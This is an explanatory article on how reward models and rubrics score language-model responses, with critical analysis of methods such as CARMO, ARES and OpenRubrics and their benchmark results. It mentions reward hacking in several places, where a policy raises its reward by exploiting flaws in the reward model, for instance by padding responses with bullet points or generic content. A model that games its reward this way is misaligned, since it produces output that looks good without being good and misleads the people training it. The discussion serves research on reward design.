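# How reward models for language models adapt their evaluation criteria to each comparison

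## Reward models, rubrics and what the criteria can depend on

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores or ranks the responses another language model gives to a prompt. Developers use these scores or rankings to train the other model or to pick the best of several outputs. A standard reward model produces a single number without explaining it. Many newer ones write out their criteria before giving a score, which raises a new design question about whether the criteria should stay the same for every prompt or change with the prompt, the response, or the particular pair of responses being compared.

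### What a reward model does

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce more responses that the reward model scores highly. Engineers usually build the reward model by copying the original language model, replacing the layers that would pick the next word with a layer that outputs one number, and training the copy on the preference data (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*).

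A reward model assigns a reward r(x,y) to a response y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy π whose own responses receive the highest average reward across the prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) presents as typical an objective that also subtracts a penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), from this average. The KL term measures how far π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model it started as, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward is only a proxy for quality. With enough optimization, a policy can raise its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model without improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking.

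The second use is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

*RubricArmor* (2026) lists group relative policy optimization (GRPO) among the common algorithms for the training step, and GRPO recurs in work on rubrics. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and the reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. A group in which every response gets the same score therefore gives the policy no training signal, and the scores within a group must be on the same scale.

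### The Bradley–Terry model

People supply comparisons, while a reward model of the standard kind outputs a number for one response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the two:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. In training, the loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, and the correction to the model's parameters is larger in the second case.

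The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change any predicted preference, so training on such pairs does not determine whether a 4 on one prompt is better than a 3 on another. Within one prompt, however, the model scores each response independently of the other, so the responses fall into a single order. If a beats b and b beats c, then a also beats c.

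*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how little one can learn from a score alone. A reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which named quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores imply a 45 per cent chance that the correct answer beats the long wrong one. Length is the obvious explanation for the higher score, but nothing in the output confirms it.

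### How researchers test reward models

Three benchmarks recur in this literature:

- RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, on prompts from chat, reasoning and safety.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measures mainly how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, on mostly new human-written prompts in six domains.
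- RM-Bench measures whether a reward model notices small errors of content, and whether it still prefers the correct response when the wrong one is longer or better formatted.

Random guessing scores 50 per cent on RewardBench and RM-Bench and 25 per cent on RewardBench 2, except in the latter's sixth domain, questions with several equally good answers, which has its own scoring. In the hardest setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 was right 46.6 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

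A reward model's benchmark score is better evidence of how well it selects responses than of how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 samples on seven downstream tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained policies with 17 reward models. The benchmark separated the poor reward models from the rest, but models scoring between about 50 and 68 produced policies of similar quality, and some high scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy on such a test is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. Much of the evidence on adaptive criteria is also benchmark accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about training than about selection.

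### Scores with and without reasons, one response or two

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response and states no criteria. A generative reward model first writes text, such as criteria, a critique or a chain of reasoning, and then gives a score or a verdict. Some hybrids write a critique and also output a number directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same number every time it is run on the same response, whereas a generative model can produce different criteria and a different critique on each run. One can therefore run a generative model repeatedly and add up the scores. Eight runs on a scale of 1 to 10 give totals from 8 to 80, which allows finer distinctions but takes eight times the compute.

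A second, independent choice is how many responses the reward model evaluates at once. In pointwise evaluation it scores one response on its own, and in pairwise evaluation it judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs but scores pointwise, while a generative reward model can evaluate either way.

Pairwise judgment suits questions of relative quality, but a reinforcement learning algorithm normally needs a number for each response. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PaTaRM* that converting pairwise verdicts into such numbers introduces approximation errors and makes training less stable. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the work of judging n responses as order n for pointwise scoring and order n² for pairwise comparison; with eight responses, that is 8 judgments against 28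 if every pair is judged once. Converting scores into preferences is easier. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that if two responses are scored under the same prompt and the same rubric, comparing their totals gives a preference. Using the same rubric for both responses is easy when the rubric is fixed, but becomes a real constraint when the rubric varies.

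### Rubrics and the weighted sum

A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for judging a response. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to make grading standards explicit. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the answer has fewer than 80 words".

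To turn a rubric into a reward, a judge (usually a language model) decides how well the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), another survey of the field, gives the common version:

S(x,y) = Σ w_j·c_j(x,y) / Σ w_j

Here c_j is the judge's score for criterion j, between 0 and 1, and w_j is that criterion's weight. If the weights are positive, dividing by their sum keeps the total between 0 and 1 however many criteria there are. With equal weights and yes-or-no judgments, as in *RubricArmor*, the score is the fraction of criteria that the response satisfies. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. Xie and colleagues rewrite such an item as a criterion that earns points when the response avoids the fault.

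Judging each criterion separately takes many calls to the judge. The science questions in the dataset have 7.5 criteria on average, so a group of eight responses to one question needs about 60 judgments. Implicit aggregation needs fewer calls because it gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score, but nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to that score. A reward model that writes a sensible rubric and aggregates implicitly may still have based its score on something else, such as length.

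Written criteria also don't help if they are the wrong ones. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o write its own principles before scoring responses in a difficult chat subset of RewardBench. Its accuracy was 75.9 per cent, against 76.1 without any principles. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8. A weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, scored 59.1 with no principles, 64.0 with its own and 68.0 with the filtered ones. The filter relied on knowing the right answers, so the filtered results show how much suitable criteria might help rather than how accurate a working system would be.

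### Five things a rubric can be a function of

Methods for producing suitable criteria differ in the information they use. We can write the rubric R as a function of that information.

A fixed rubric is a constant, R: the same list of criteria applies to every prompt in a task, domain or dataset. According to *PReMISE* (2026), the most prominent examples are published model specifications and constitutions, in which a developer sets out how its models should behave.

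A person or a model writes a prompt-specific rubric, R(x), from the prompt before any response exists. The same criteria then apply to every response to that prompt. For example, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Wolfe discusses in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*.

The reward model writes a response-specific rubric, R(x,y), from the prompt x and the single response y that it is evaluating. PaTaRM, for example, adds such criteria to a shared set. The model may therefore score two responses to the same prompt against different lists of criteria.

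The reward model writes a pair-specific rubric, R(x, y_a, y_b), for a single comparison, based on the differences between the two responses. Open Rubric System (OpenRS), which Shan and Shao list as "pairwise adaptive", uses this kind of rubric.

The fifth possibility is a rubric that changes over training, written R_t, where t is the training step. Dependence on the training step can be combined with the other kinds. In *EvoLM* (2026), for instance, the model that writes the rubrics takes only the question x as input, but it keeps learning as the policy does, partly from pairs of a current response and one from an earlier step. Its rubrics therefore have the form R_t(x).

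The surveys make these distinctions somewhat differently. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, and a rubric for a particular prompt as the result of conditioning on that prompt. This describes the step from R to R(x) well, but it is less useful for criteria that depend on the responses, because the conditioning variables they name are the prompt, the domain and the language. They also acknowledge that many systems do no actual Bayesian updating.

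*The Rules of the Game* sorts methods by the information used to write the rubric, which may be the query alone, the query with a good answer or supporting evidence, the query with a labelled pair of responses, or the policy's own outputs during training. This classification is useful, but its categories don't match those of the one above. If a model writes a rubric from an expert's reference answer and a judge then applies it to a thousand new responses, the rubric is the same for all of them, so it behaves like R(x). The same is true of a rubric derived from an old pair with a known winner and applied to new responses. A rubric is pair-specific in the sense used here only if it depends on the two responses being judged, and in that case the reward model isn't given a label showing which one is better.

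The type of rubric a reward model uses does not determine the type of score it produces. DeepSeek-GRM, a model from Liu and colleagues, writes its principles from the prompt and the responses it is given. Its rubric is response-specific when there is one response and pair-specific when there are two, but even with a pair-specific rubric it gives each response its own score.

A scalar reward model's score r(x,y) is a function of the prompt and the response, so the model can in principle penalise length where the prompt sets a limit and ignore it where the prompt does not. It can respond to the same information as R(x,y), but its criteria are implicit in its parameters, where no one can read or edit them. Since scalar models already take context as input, the argument for adaptive rubrics has to be more than that context matters. It has to be that writing the criteria down makes the judgment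 more accurate, harder to exploit or easier to check.

### An example

Take the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in under 80 words". Answer A is accurate but runs to 110 words. Answer B has 60 words but says the sky reflects the sea. Suppose both use words that a child would know. Rubrics under the first four schemes might look like this:

| Scheme | A rubric that a reward model might use |
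|---|---|
| Fixed, R | The response is accurate, clear and helpful. |
| Prompt-specific, R(x) | The response names the scattering of sunlight as the cause, stays under 80 words and uses words a ten-year-old knows. |
| Response-specific, R(x,y) | For A: the response keeps to the word limit and has no sentence a child could do without; for B: the cause it gives for the colour is the true one. |
| Pair-specific, R(x, y_a, y_b) | The correct cause counts for more than keeping to the word limit, and vocabulary does not count because the two responses are equal on it. |

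A probably wins under the fixed rubric, but partly because no item mentions the word limit, so A may lose no points for exceeding it. The prompt-specific rubric includes the limit, but with equal weights A and B each meet two of the three criteria and score 0.67. If a GRPO group consisted of just these two answers, the policy would learn nothing from it. With weights of 3 for the cause, 2 for the length and 1 for the vocabulary, A gets 4/6 and B gets 3/6. Someone who has to print the text on a small card might well reverse the first two weights, and B would then win.

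The response-specific rubrics identify each answer's weak point, but they score A on length and B on physics, so it is unclear what comparing the two totals would mean. The pair-specific rubric directly compares B's wrong explanation with A's roughly 30 extra words. However, the reward model decides which flaw matters more while writing the criteria, with both answers in view, so if it already preferred A for some other reason, it could write a rubric that makes A win.

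## The case against one fixed rubric

The argument against a single fixed rubric is that what makes a response good depends on the prompt. One list of criteria for all prompts therefore leaves out things that matter for some prompts and includes things that are irrelevant to others. A policy trained on the resulting scores then learns to neglect what the list omits and to supply what it rewards, even where the prompt doesn't call for it. Even if this argument is right, rubrics written for each case are better only if a model can write the right criteria and apply them.

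### Preferences depend on a context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that two people comparing the same pair of responses may agree only about 65 per cent of the time. One reason is that the prompt alone often doesn't settle which response is better. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where that person lives. Annotators fill in the missing context for themselves, and a reward model trained on their choices can absorb their unstated assumptions.

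Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the judgment into two steps. A person or a model first chooses a context, and the reward model then compares the responses within that context. The context can describe a user, a situation, or just the features that matter, so writing a rubric is one way of choosing a context.

They derive a bound on the error of this procedure. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two responses in context z, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, and let p(z|x) be the probability of that context given the prompt x. The overall difference is the average over contexts, Δ = Σ_z p(z|x)·Δ_z. Hats mark the reward model's own estimates of these quantities. Then:

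|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z|x)·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z|·|p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|

The first sum measures misjudgment within each context, and the second measures mistakes about which context applies. If there is one true context c and the model settles on ĉ, the bound becomes:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

This is only an upper limit on the error, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and a technical answer is better than a plain one by 2. If told the user is a doctor, the model would estimate the difference at 1, but it misclassifies the user as a pharmacist and estimates 2. Each mistake adds 1 to the bound, making it 2, while the actual error is zero. The derivation also assumes that a response's value is its average over the possible contexts, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard reward modelling does not follow this rule.

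Using a fixed rubric amounts to choosing the same context for every prompt, so the second term can be large when a prompt needs a different one. An adaptive rubric can reduce that term, but only if it suits the prompt. It can also make the problem look easier than it is. In the extreme case, the chosen context could be the sentence "The preferred response is B", which would make judging trivial but choosing the context as hard as the original comparison.

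### Whether models follow the criteria they are given

To test the second step, judging within a context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the preferred response depends on the context. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if it is discussion of the effect on the food industry. Every item is paired with another whose criterion reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the criteria can only score about 50 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people who checked 100 items agreed with its labels on 97.

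When the criterion was stated, models that had no training on this data scored between 68 and 93 per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo at 90.1. In a second version, the model had to work out what mattered from a description of the user's situation. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 74.8 per cent, and no model without that training exceeded 81.1. Stating the criteria outright evidently helps, at least when they are the right ones. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained on such data reached 98.5 and 96.2 per cent on the two versions.

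They then tried criteria that conflict with a model's usual preferences. One instruction said that the user was collecting bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two responses, a model that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with the human votes. UltraRM, a scalar reward model, agreed with the votes 77.1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 71.9 per cent with it. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 72.0 to 39.3 per cent, where a complete reversal would have given 28.0. On another dataset, the small instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 fell only from 88.3 to 86.5 per cent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely.

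Choosing the context is a separate problem. For ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-4 wrote a plausible context after reading the prompt and both responses. This raised the specially trained reward model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had preferred, its contexts raised accuracy to 90.9 per cent. Some of that gain must come from the context giving away the answer. Still, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with filtered principles, where good criteria helped much more than criteria a model wrote without knowing the answer.

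A single context can guide a reward model's judgments across many prompts if the model can infer what it implies for each one. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would. With no information about the user, their reward model agreed with these labels 52.8 per cent of the time on average. Agreement rose to 80.3 per cent with one fixed profile per user, applied to every prompt, and to 76.2 per cent with a profile inferred from only 32 of the user's choices.

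### How CARMO writes and applies criteria

Having a model write new criteria for each prompt before scoring goes back at least to *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024). The paper's motivating example is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. If the preferred answers in the training data often contained lists, a reward model may have learned to favour lists. A policy trained with that reward model would then give the student an outline instead of the argument they needed.

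CARMO (Context-Aware Reward Modeling) works in three steps. A strong language model reads the prompt x and writes a set of criteria C(x) = {c_1, …, c_n}, such as depth of explanation or logical flow. A judge gives the response a score s_j on each criterion. A weighted sum, with weights β_j, turns these into a total. In the absolute setting, the judge rates one response y, with the help of a reference answer r:

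S(x, C(x), r, y) = Σ_j β_j·s_j(x, r, y)

In the relative setting, it scores two responses separately against the same criteria, and the one with the higher total wins:

S(x, C(x), y_a) = Σ_j β_j·s_j(x, y_a)

S(x, C(x), y_b) = Σ_j β_j·s_j(x, y_b)

The two totals are comparable because both lines use the same C(x). Totals for different prompts may not be, since this formula doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. The user can also show the reference answer or both responses to the model that writes the criteria. If the model sees both responses, the rubric is specific to that pair, even though it is still written as C(x).

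Gupta and colleagues tested CARMO with one model call and with two. With one call, the model writes the criteria and scores together, so two responses to the same prompt may be scored on different criteria. With two calls, it writes the criteria first and then applies them to every response. Using GPT-4o, the two-call version did better on almost every subset of RewardBench.

### What the two theorems prove

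Gupta and colleagues back the method with two theorems, which they offer as insight into how other methods fail, not as a refutation of those methods in practice. Even so, the theorems do not fully support the surrounding argument.

Theorem 1 compares two models that predict the true reward R as a weighted sum of n criteria plus a constant, with weights chosen to minimise the mean squared error. A criterion is relevant if the absolute value of its covariance with R is at least δ, and spurious if that value is at most some small ε. One model has k spurious criteria among its n, while the other has only relevant ones. According to the theorem, the model with only relevant criteria has strictly lower error if the spurious criteria are uncorrelated with the relevant ones and do not predict R in combination.

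In this comparison, the model with only relevant criteria represents CARMO. The theorem therefore assumes that an adaptive rubric contains only relevant criteria, which is what its defenders have to show. The proof does not rely on adaptation, so a fixed list that happened to contain only relevant criteria would win for the same reason.

The statement also fails to require that the two models share their relevant criteria, so the model with a spurious criterion could have a much better relevant one. For example, with everything scaled to a variance of 1, one model might use a criterion that has a correlation of 0.9 with R and a spurious criterion that has none. Its error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The other model might use only relevant criteria, two of them, uncorrelated with each other and each with a correlation of 0.3 with R. Its error is 1 − 0.3² − 0.3² = 0.82, which is far worse. The theorem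 does hold if the second model keeps all the first's relevant criteria and replaces the spurious ones with criteria that add new information, but it then amounts to little more than the observation that useful information improves a prediction.

Theorem 1 also does not describe reward hacking, because its weights are optimal for the prompts and responses used to test the models. A spurious criterion such as "uses bullet points" therefore gets a weight near zero and only takes up a place in the list. Reward hacking requires a criterion that keeps its weight after it has stopped tracking quality, as happens when a policy learns to add bullet points to every response.

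Theorem 2 shows that for any fixed rubric with finitely many criteria, some reward R has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria, so no weighted sum predicts R better than always guessing its average. The proof treats each criterion as a vector in the space of all functions of prompts and responses. The n criteria span at most n dimensions, and the space has more than n, so some function is at right angles to all the criteria. This function serves as R.

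The R in this proof is made to defeat one particular rubric. There is no reason to think R resembles what people want from a response, which usually correlates somewhat with accuracy or clarity.

A bigger difficulty is that the proof also applies to an adaptive rubric. Suppose a reward model writes n criteria for each prompt. Define c_1(x,y) as the score of response y on the first criterion for prompt x, c_2(x,y) as its score on the second, and so on. c_1 may test a word limit on one prompt and a medical diagnosis on another, but it is still one function of the prompt and the response. The adaptive rubric therefore consists of n such functions, and Theorem 2 gives a reward that is uncorrelated with all of them. Varying the weights from prompt to prompt does not avoid the problem, because one can repeat the construction separately for each prompt that has more than n + 1 possible responses.

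Gupta and colleagues informally conjecture that adaptive criteria escape Theorem 2, because a model that can keep adding criteria could in principle find some that correlate with a new reward. That is true if the model can identify the new reward. A model that has only the prompt must predict it, and a wrong prediction is the error of choosing the wrong context in the bound from Pitis and colleagues.

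If 100 kinds of prompt each needed five criteria of their own, a fixed rubric that covered them all would have 500 criteria, and 495 of them would be irrelevant to any one response. An adaptive rubric would need only five at a time. Adaptive rubrics can therefore express a wider range of standards than a fixed rubric of the same length, although nothing guarantees that they will include the right criteria for each response.

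A defender of fixed rubrics can answer that general criteria apply to many cases. A judge using the criterion "The response follows every instruction in the prompt" would have caught the 110-word answer about the blue sky, even though the criterion doesn't mention a word limit. But the judge still has to work out what the criterion requires in each case, so it adapts the rubric without writing the adaptation down. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 74.8 per cent when it had to infer what mattered from a description of the situation, which suggests that writing down the specific requirements can improve the judgment.

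### CARMO against a fixed list on benchmarks

Gupta and colleagues compared CARMO on RewardBench with two other prompts. With "Baseline", the model gives a verdict without criteria or explanation. With "LLM as Judge", it first gives a short explanation and always considers the same six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The second comparison is more informative because those factors are in effect a fixed rubric. The table gives the unweighted mean of the accuracy figures they reported for the four parts of the benchmark, in per cent.

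| Judge model | No criteria | Fixed list | CARMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.9 | 84.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |

CARMO's advantage over the fixed list is less than two points for GPT-4o and Llama, and disappears for GPT-4. The large gain for GPT-4o-mini comes almost entirely from the difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.6 to 85.7 per cent. The larger GPT-4o reached only 82.4 per cent with the same method, so the GPT-4o-mini result is an odd one to rely on. On the same questions, asking for a verdict without any criteria beat CARMO for both GPT-4 (80.2 against 78.0) and Llama (73.9 against 69.2).

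Results on three other tests of agreement with preference labels were similar. With GPT-4o as the judge, CARMO scored 93.3 per cent on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 88.5 for the fixed list and 91.4 for Prometheus, an evaluation method that relies on supplied score rubrics. CARMO beat the fixed list by about 1.5 points on the other two tests. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the fixed list scored slightly higher on one of them, 54.3 to 53.8.

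They also used CARMO to label training data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and scored the responses. They then trained two base models on either the original or the new labels. With Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the new labels raised Mistral 7B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 13.8 to 16.3 per cent. With a method that uses several responses per prompt, it rose from 14.9 to 21.1 per cent.

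After AlpacaEval's correction for length, that second gain was much smaller, from 20.3 to 22.6. Longer responses probably account for much of the uncorrected gain, although length is one of the superficial features that CARMO is supposed to discount. The comparison also replaced the whole labelling procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria. Finally, the policies learned from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so the comparison doesn't test the argument that a policy can find and exploit a reward model's weaknesses during training.

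### Fixed and instance-specific rubrics in training

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to testing the argument, because they trained policies by reinforcement learning and changed only the reward.

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that turns ordinary documents into training questions. For each question, a language model also writes a reference answer and a weighted rubric averaging about 11 criteria. Some criteria have negative weights, for faults such as leaving out an important distinction. The model writes the rubric before the policy answers, so the rubric is prompt-specific. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model using GRPO, with a 32-billion-parameter model judging its responses.

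They compared four rewards on the same questions: an overall score from a judge with no rubric, a general rubric with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, the question-specific rubric, and a score for similarity to the reference answer. The table shows results for the three benchmarks that grade responses on several dimensions, the average of all seven benchmarks, and the average without IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions about things like length, format and keywords. The last column is calculated from their figures.

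| Reward | IFEval | HealthBench | WritingBench | Average | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without rubric | 34.20 | 44.43 | 38.84 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| General rubric | 45.66 | 45.97 | 39.19 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| Question-specific rubric | 54.88 | 41.45 | 38.24 | 52.69 | 52.32 |
| Similarity to reference | 10.54 | 50.13 | 37.12 | 46.25 | 52.20 |

The question-specific rubric has the best average, 0.90 points ahead of the general one. It came first or tied for first on five of the seven benchmarks, but Li and colleagues note that no strategy was best on all of them. Without IFEval, the general rubric has the best average, and all four strategies fall within 0.73 points of one another. The results come from one small model and are reported without error margins, so they cannot establish differences of that size.

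The gain of 9.22 points on IFEval fits the argument for adaptation, because instructions about format and length differ from prompt to prompt and a list of accuracy, completeness and clarity doesn't cover them. The result on HealthBench is harder to explain. The policy trained on question-specific criteria had the lowest score of the four, below even the one trained with no rubric. The benchmark should suit that policy, since the physicians' criteria also differ from one conversation to the next. Li and colleagues suggest that broad dimensions of quality are already effective in some settings. Alternatively, the criteria the model wrote may not have matched the physicians' criteria.

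In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on a much narrower task. Their policy reads a scientific paper, identifies a weakness of a given type and proposes a revision. They trained it first on examples and then with GRPO. Before the GRPO stage, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each training case, using several of the policy's outputs, a human-written reference and a reference it had generated itself. Each rubric contained hard constraints, whose violation gave a reward of zero, and weighted softer requirements. Ma and colleagues call these rubrics "candidate-aware", but each one stayed fixed during training and applied to all new responses to the same case, so in use it behaved like a prompt-specific rubric.

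| Training | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Revision: actionability | Revision: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric for the task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, judge without rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, candidate-aware rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

After training with the fixed rubric, the policy did worse on three of the four scores than before reinforcement learning. The policy may have exploited the rubric by learning to write generic reviews that satisfied its broad criteria. It is just as possible that the rubric provided too little signal because the responses in a group often met the general criteria equally well. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

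The size of the advantage for candidate-aware rubrics is also uncertain. These rubrics drew on reference answers and the policy's earlier mistakes, which a fixed rubric for the whole task could not have included. GPT-5.4 wrote them, scored the semantic criteria during training and judged the results in the table. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on one model for so many roles. People who compared the finished system with other systems largely agreed with GPT-5.4, but they did not compare types of rubric.

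The two experiments gave opposite results when comparing a fixed rubric with no rubric. In ARES, the general rubric beat the judge without one by 2.26 points on average, while in ActReview it was between 4.4 and 8.3 points worse on every score. A fixed rubric may do worse when its criteria are poorly chosen, because they direct the judge away from features of a particular response that it would otherwise consider.

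A list written for the prompt can have the same drawback. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, share the premise that a reward must specify what counts as success for each prompt. On RewardBench 2, however, their judge scored 77.0 using only prompt-specific rubrics and 80.0 when it gave each response an overall mark instead. Combining the rubric scores with the overall marks gave 84.7. They attribute the improvement to qualities of the whole response that separate criteria can miss, such as coherence and the balance between competing requirements.

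## Criteria written from the prompt alone

A developer can write a rubric for a prompt once and reuse it for any number of responses to that prompt. But the writer has to predict what will separate good responses from bad ones without seeing any. Developers can prompt a language model to list the criteria, as in the two-call version of CARMO, or train a model to write them using past comparisons whose outcomes are known.

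### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a rubric writer on public preference data covering general chat, instruction following, science and medicine. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For one instruction-following dataset, the preference labels came from programs that checked whether a response met every constraint. For the science and medical prompts, existing reward models ranked the responses, so the rubrics may reflect those models' preferences.

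GPT-4.1-mini read each prompt together with both responses and their labels, and turned them into a rubric in three steps:

1. It listed the explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a length limit. These became hard rules.
2. It listed concrete reasons why the preferred response was better.
3. It restated each reason as a general principle and dropped any item that still mentioned particular facts, names or topics.

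In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The resulting hard rule is to rewrite the sentence in its negative form. The principles are to preserve the original meaning while negating it and to keep the grammatical structure. Both responses arguably satisfy the hard rule, so the principles are needed to tell them apart.

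The third step keeps details of two particular answers out of a rubric meant for other answers, but it can also remove useful facts. The earlier rubric for the blue-sky prompt included an item on the scattering of sunlight. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions would rule that item out. The rubric could then only require an accurate explanation, and the judge would have to supply the cause of the colour.

Some of the rubrics did not explain the preference they came from. To remove them, Liu and colleagues gave a judge each rubric and the two responses without preference labels, and kept the rubric only if the judge picked the preferred response. When a prompt had more than two ranked responses, the judge had to be right on at least half of the possible pairs, and only the pairs it got right stayed in the training data. For example, four ranked responses make six pairs, so a rubric that led to three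 correct verdicts passed and contributed three training examples.

Passing this filter is weak evidence that a rubric is good. If the judge chose between the two responses at random, half of all rubrics would pass, and if it could pick the better response unaided, a useless rubric might pass. The filter also discards every pair the judge got wrong, which probably removes many of the difficult comparisons where good criteria would matter most.

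Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, one as the rubric writer and one as the judge. The writer's loss on an example is

−Σ_k log p(r_k | x, r_1, …, r_(k−1))

where x is the prompt and r_k is the k-th token (a word or part of a word) of the filtered rubric. The two responses do not appear in this formula. They shaped the rubric that the writer imitates, but the writer learns to produce it from the prompt alone. The judge learns from the prompt, the rubric and both responses. In use, the writer produces a rubric for a new prompt, and the judge compares the responses under it.

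The finished system averaged 70.1 per cent on a collection of reward-model tests, against 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics and judged by them. Training changed both the writer and the judge, so it is unclear how much of the 12.4-point gain came from better criteria. The tests mostly covered chat and instruction following, and they left out all the safety questions from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which is an important omission.

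Liu and colleagues also used the system's verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization, which raised its IFEval score from 77.3 to 79.5. Training it instead on verdicts from Skywork, a scalar reward model, lowered the score to 76.0.

### Training the writer and the judge in turn

The writer in that system imitates another model's rubrics, and its training never tests whether its own rubrics help the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, added such a test. Their system, Rubric-ARM, trains both models to maximise

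E[1(o = o*)], with R drawn from writer(x) and o drawn from judge(x, y_a, y_b, R)

Here o is the judge's verdict, o* is the correct label, and 1(o = o*) equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Both models first learn to imitate existing rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then trains them alternately.

The writer stays frozen while the judge trains. For each pair, the writer supplies one rubric, and the judge reuses it over several updates. The judge receives one reward for a correct verdict and another for following the required format, which includes addressing each criterion in turn.

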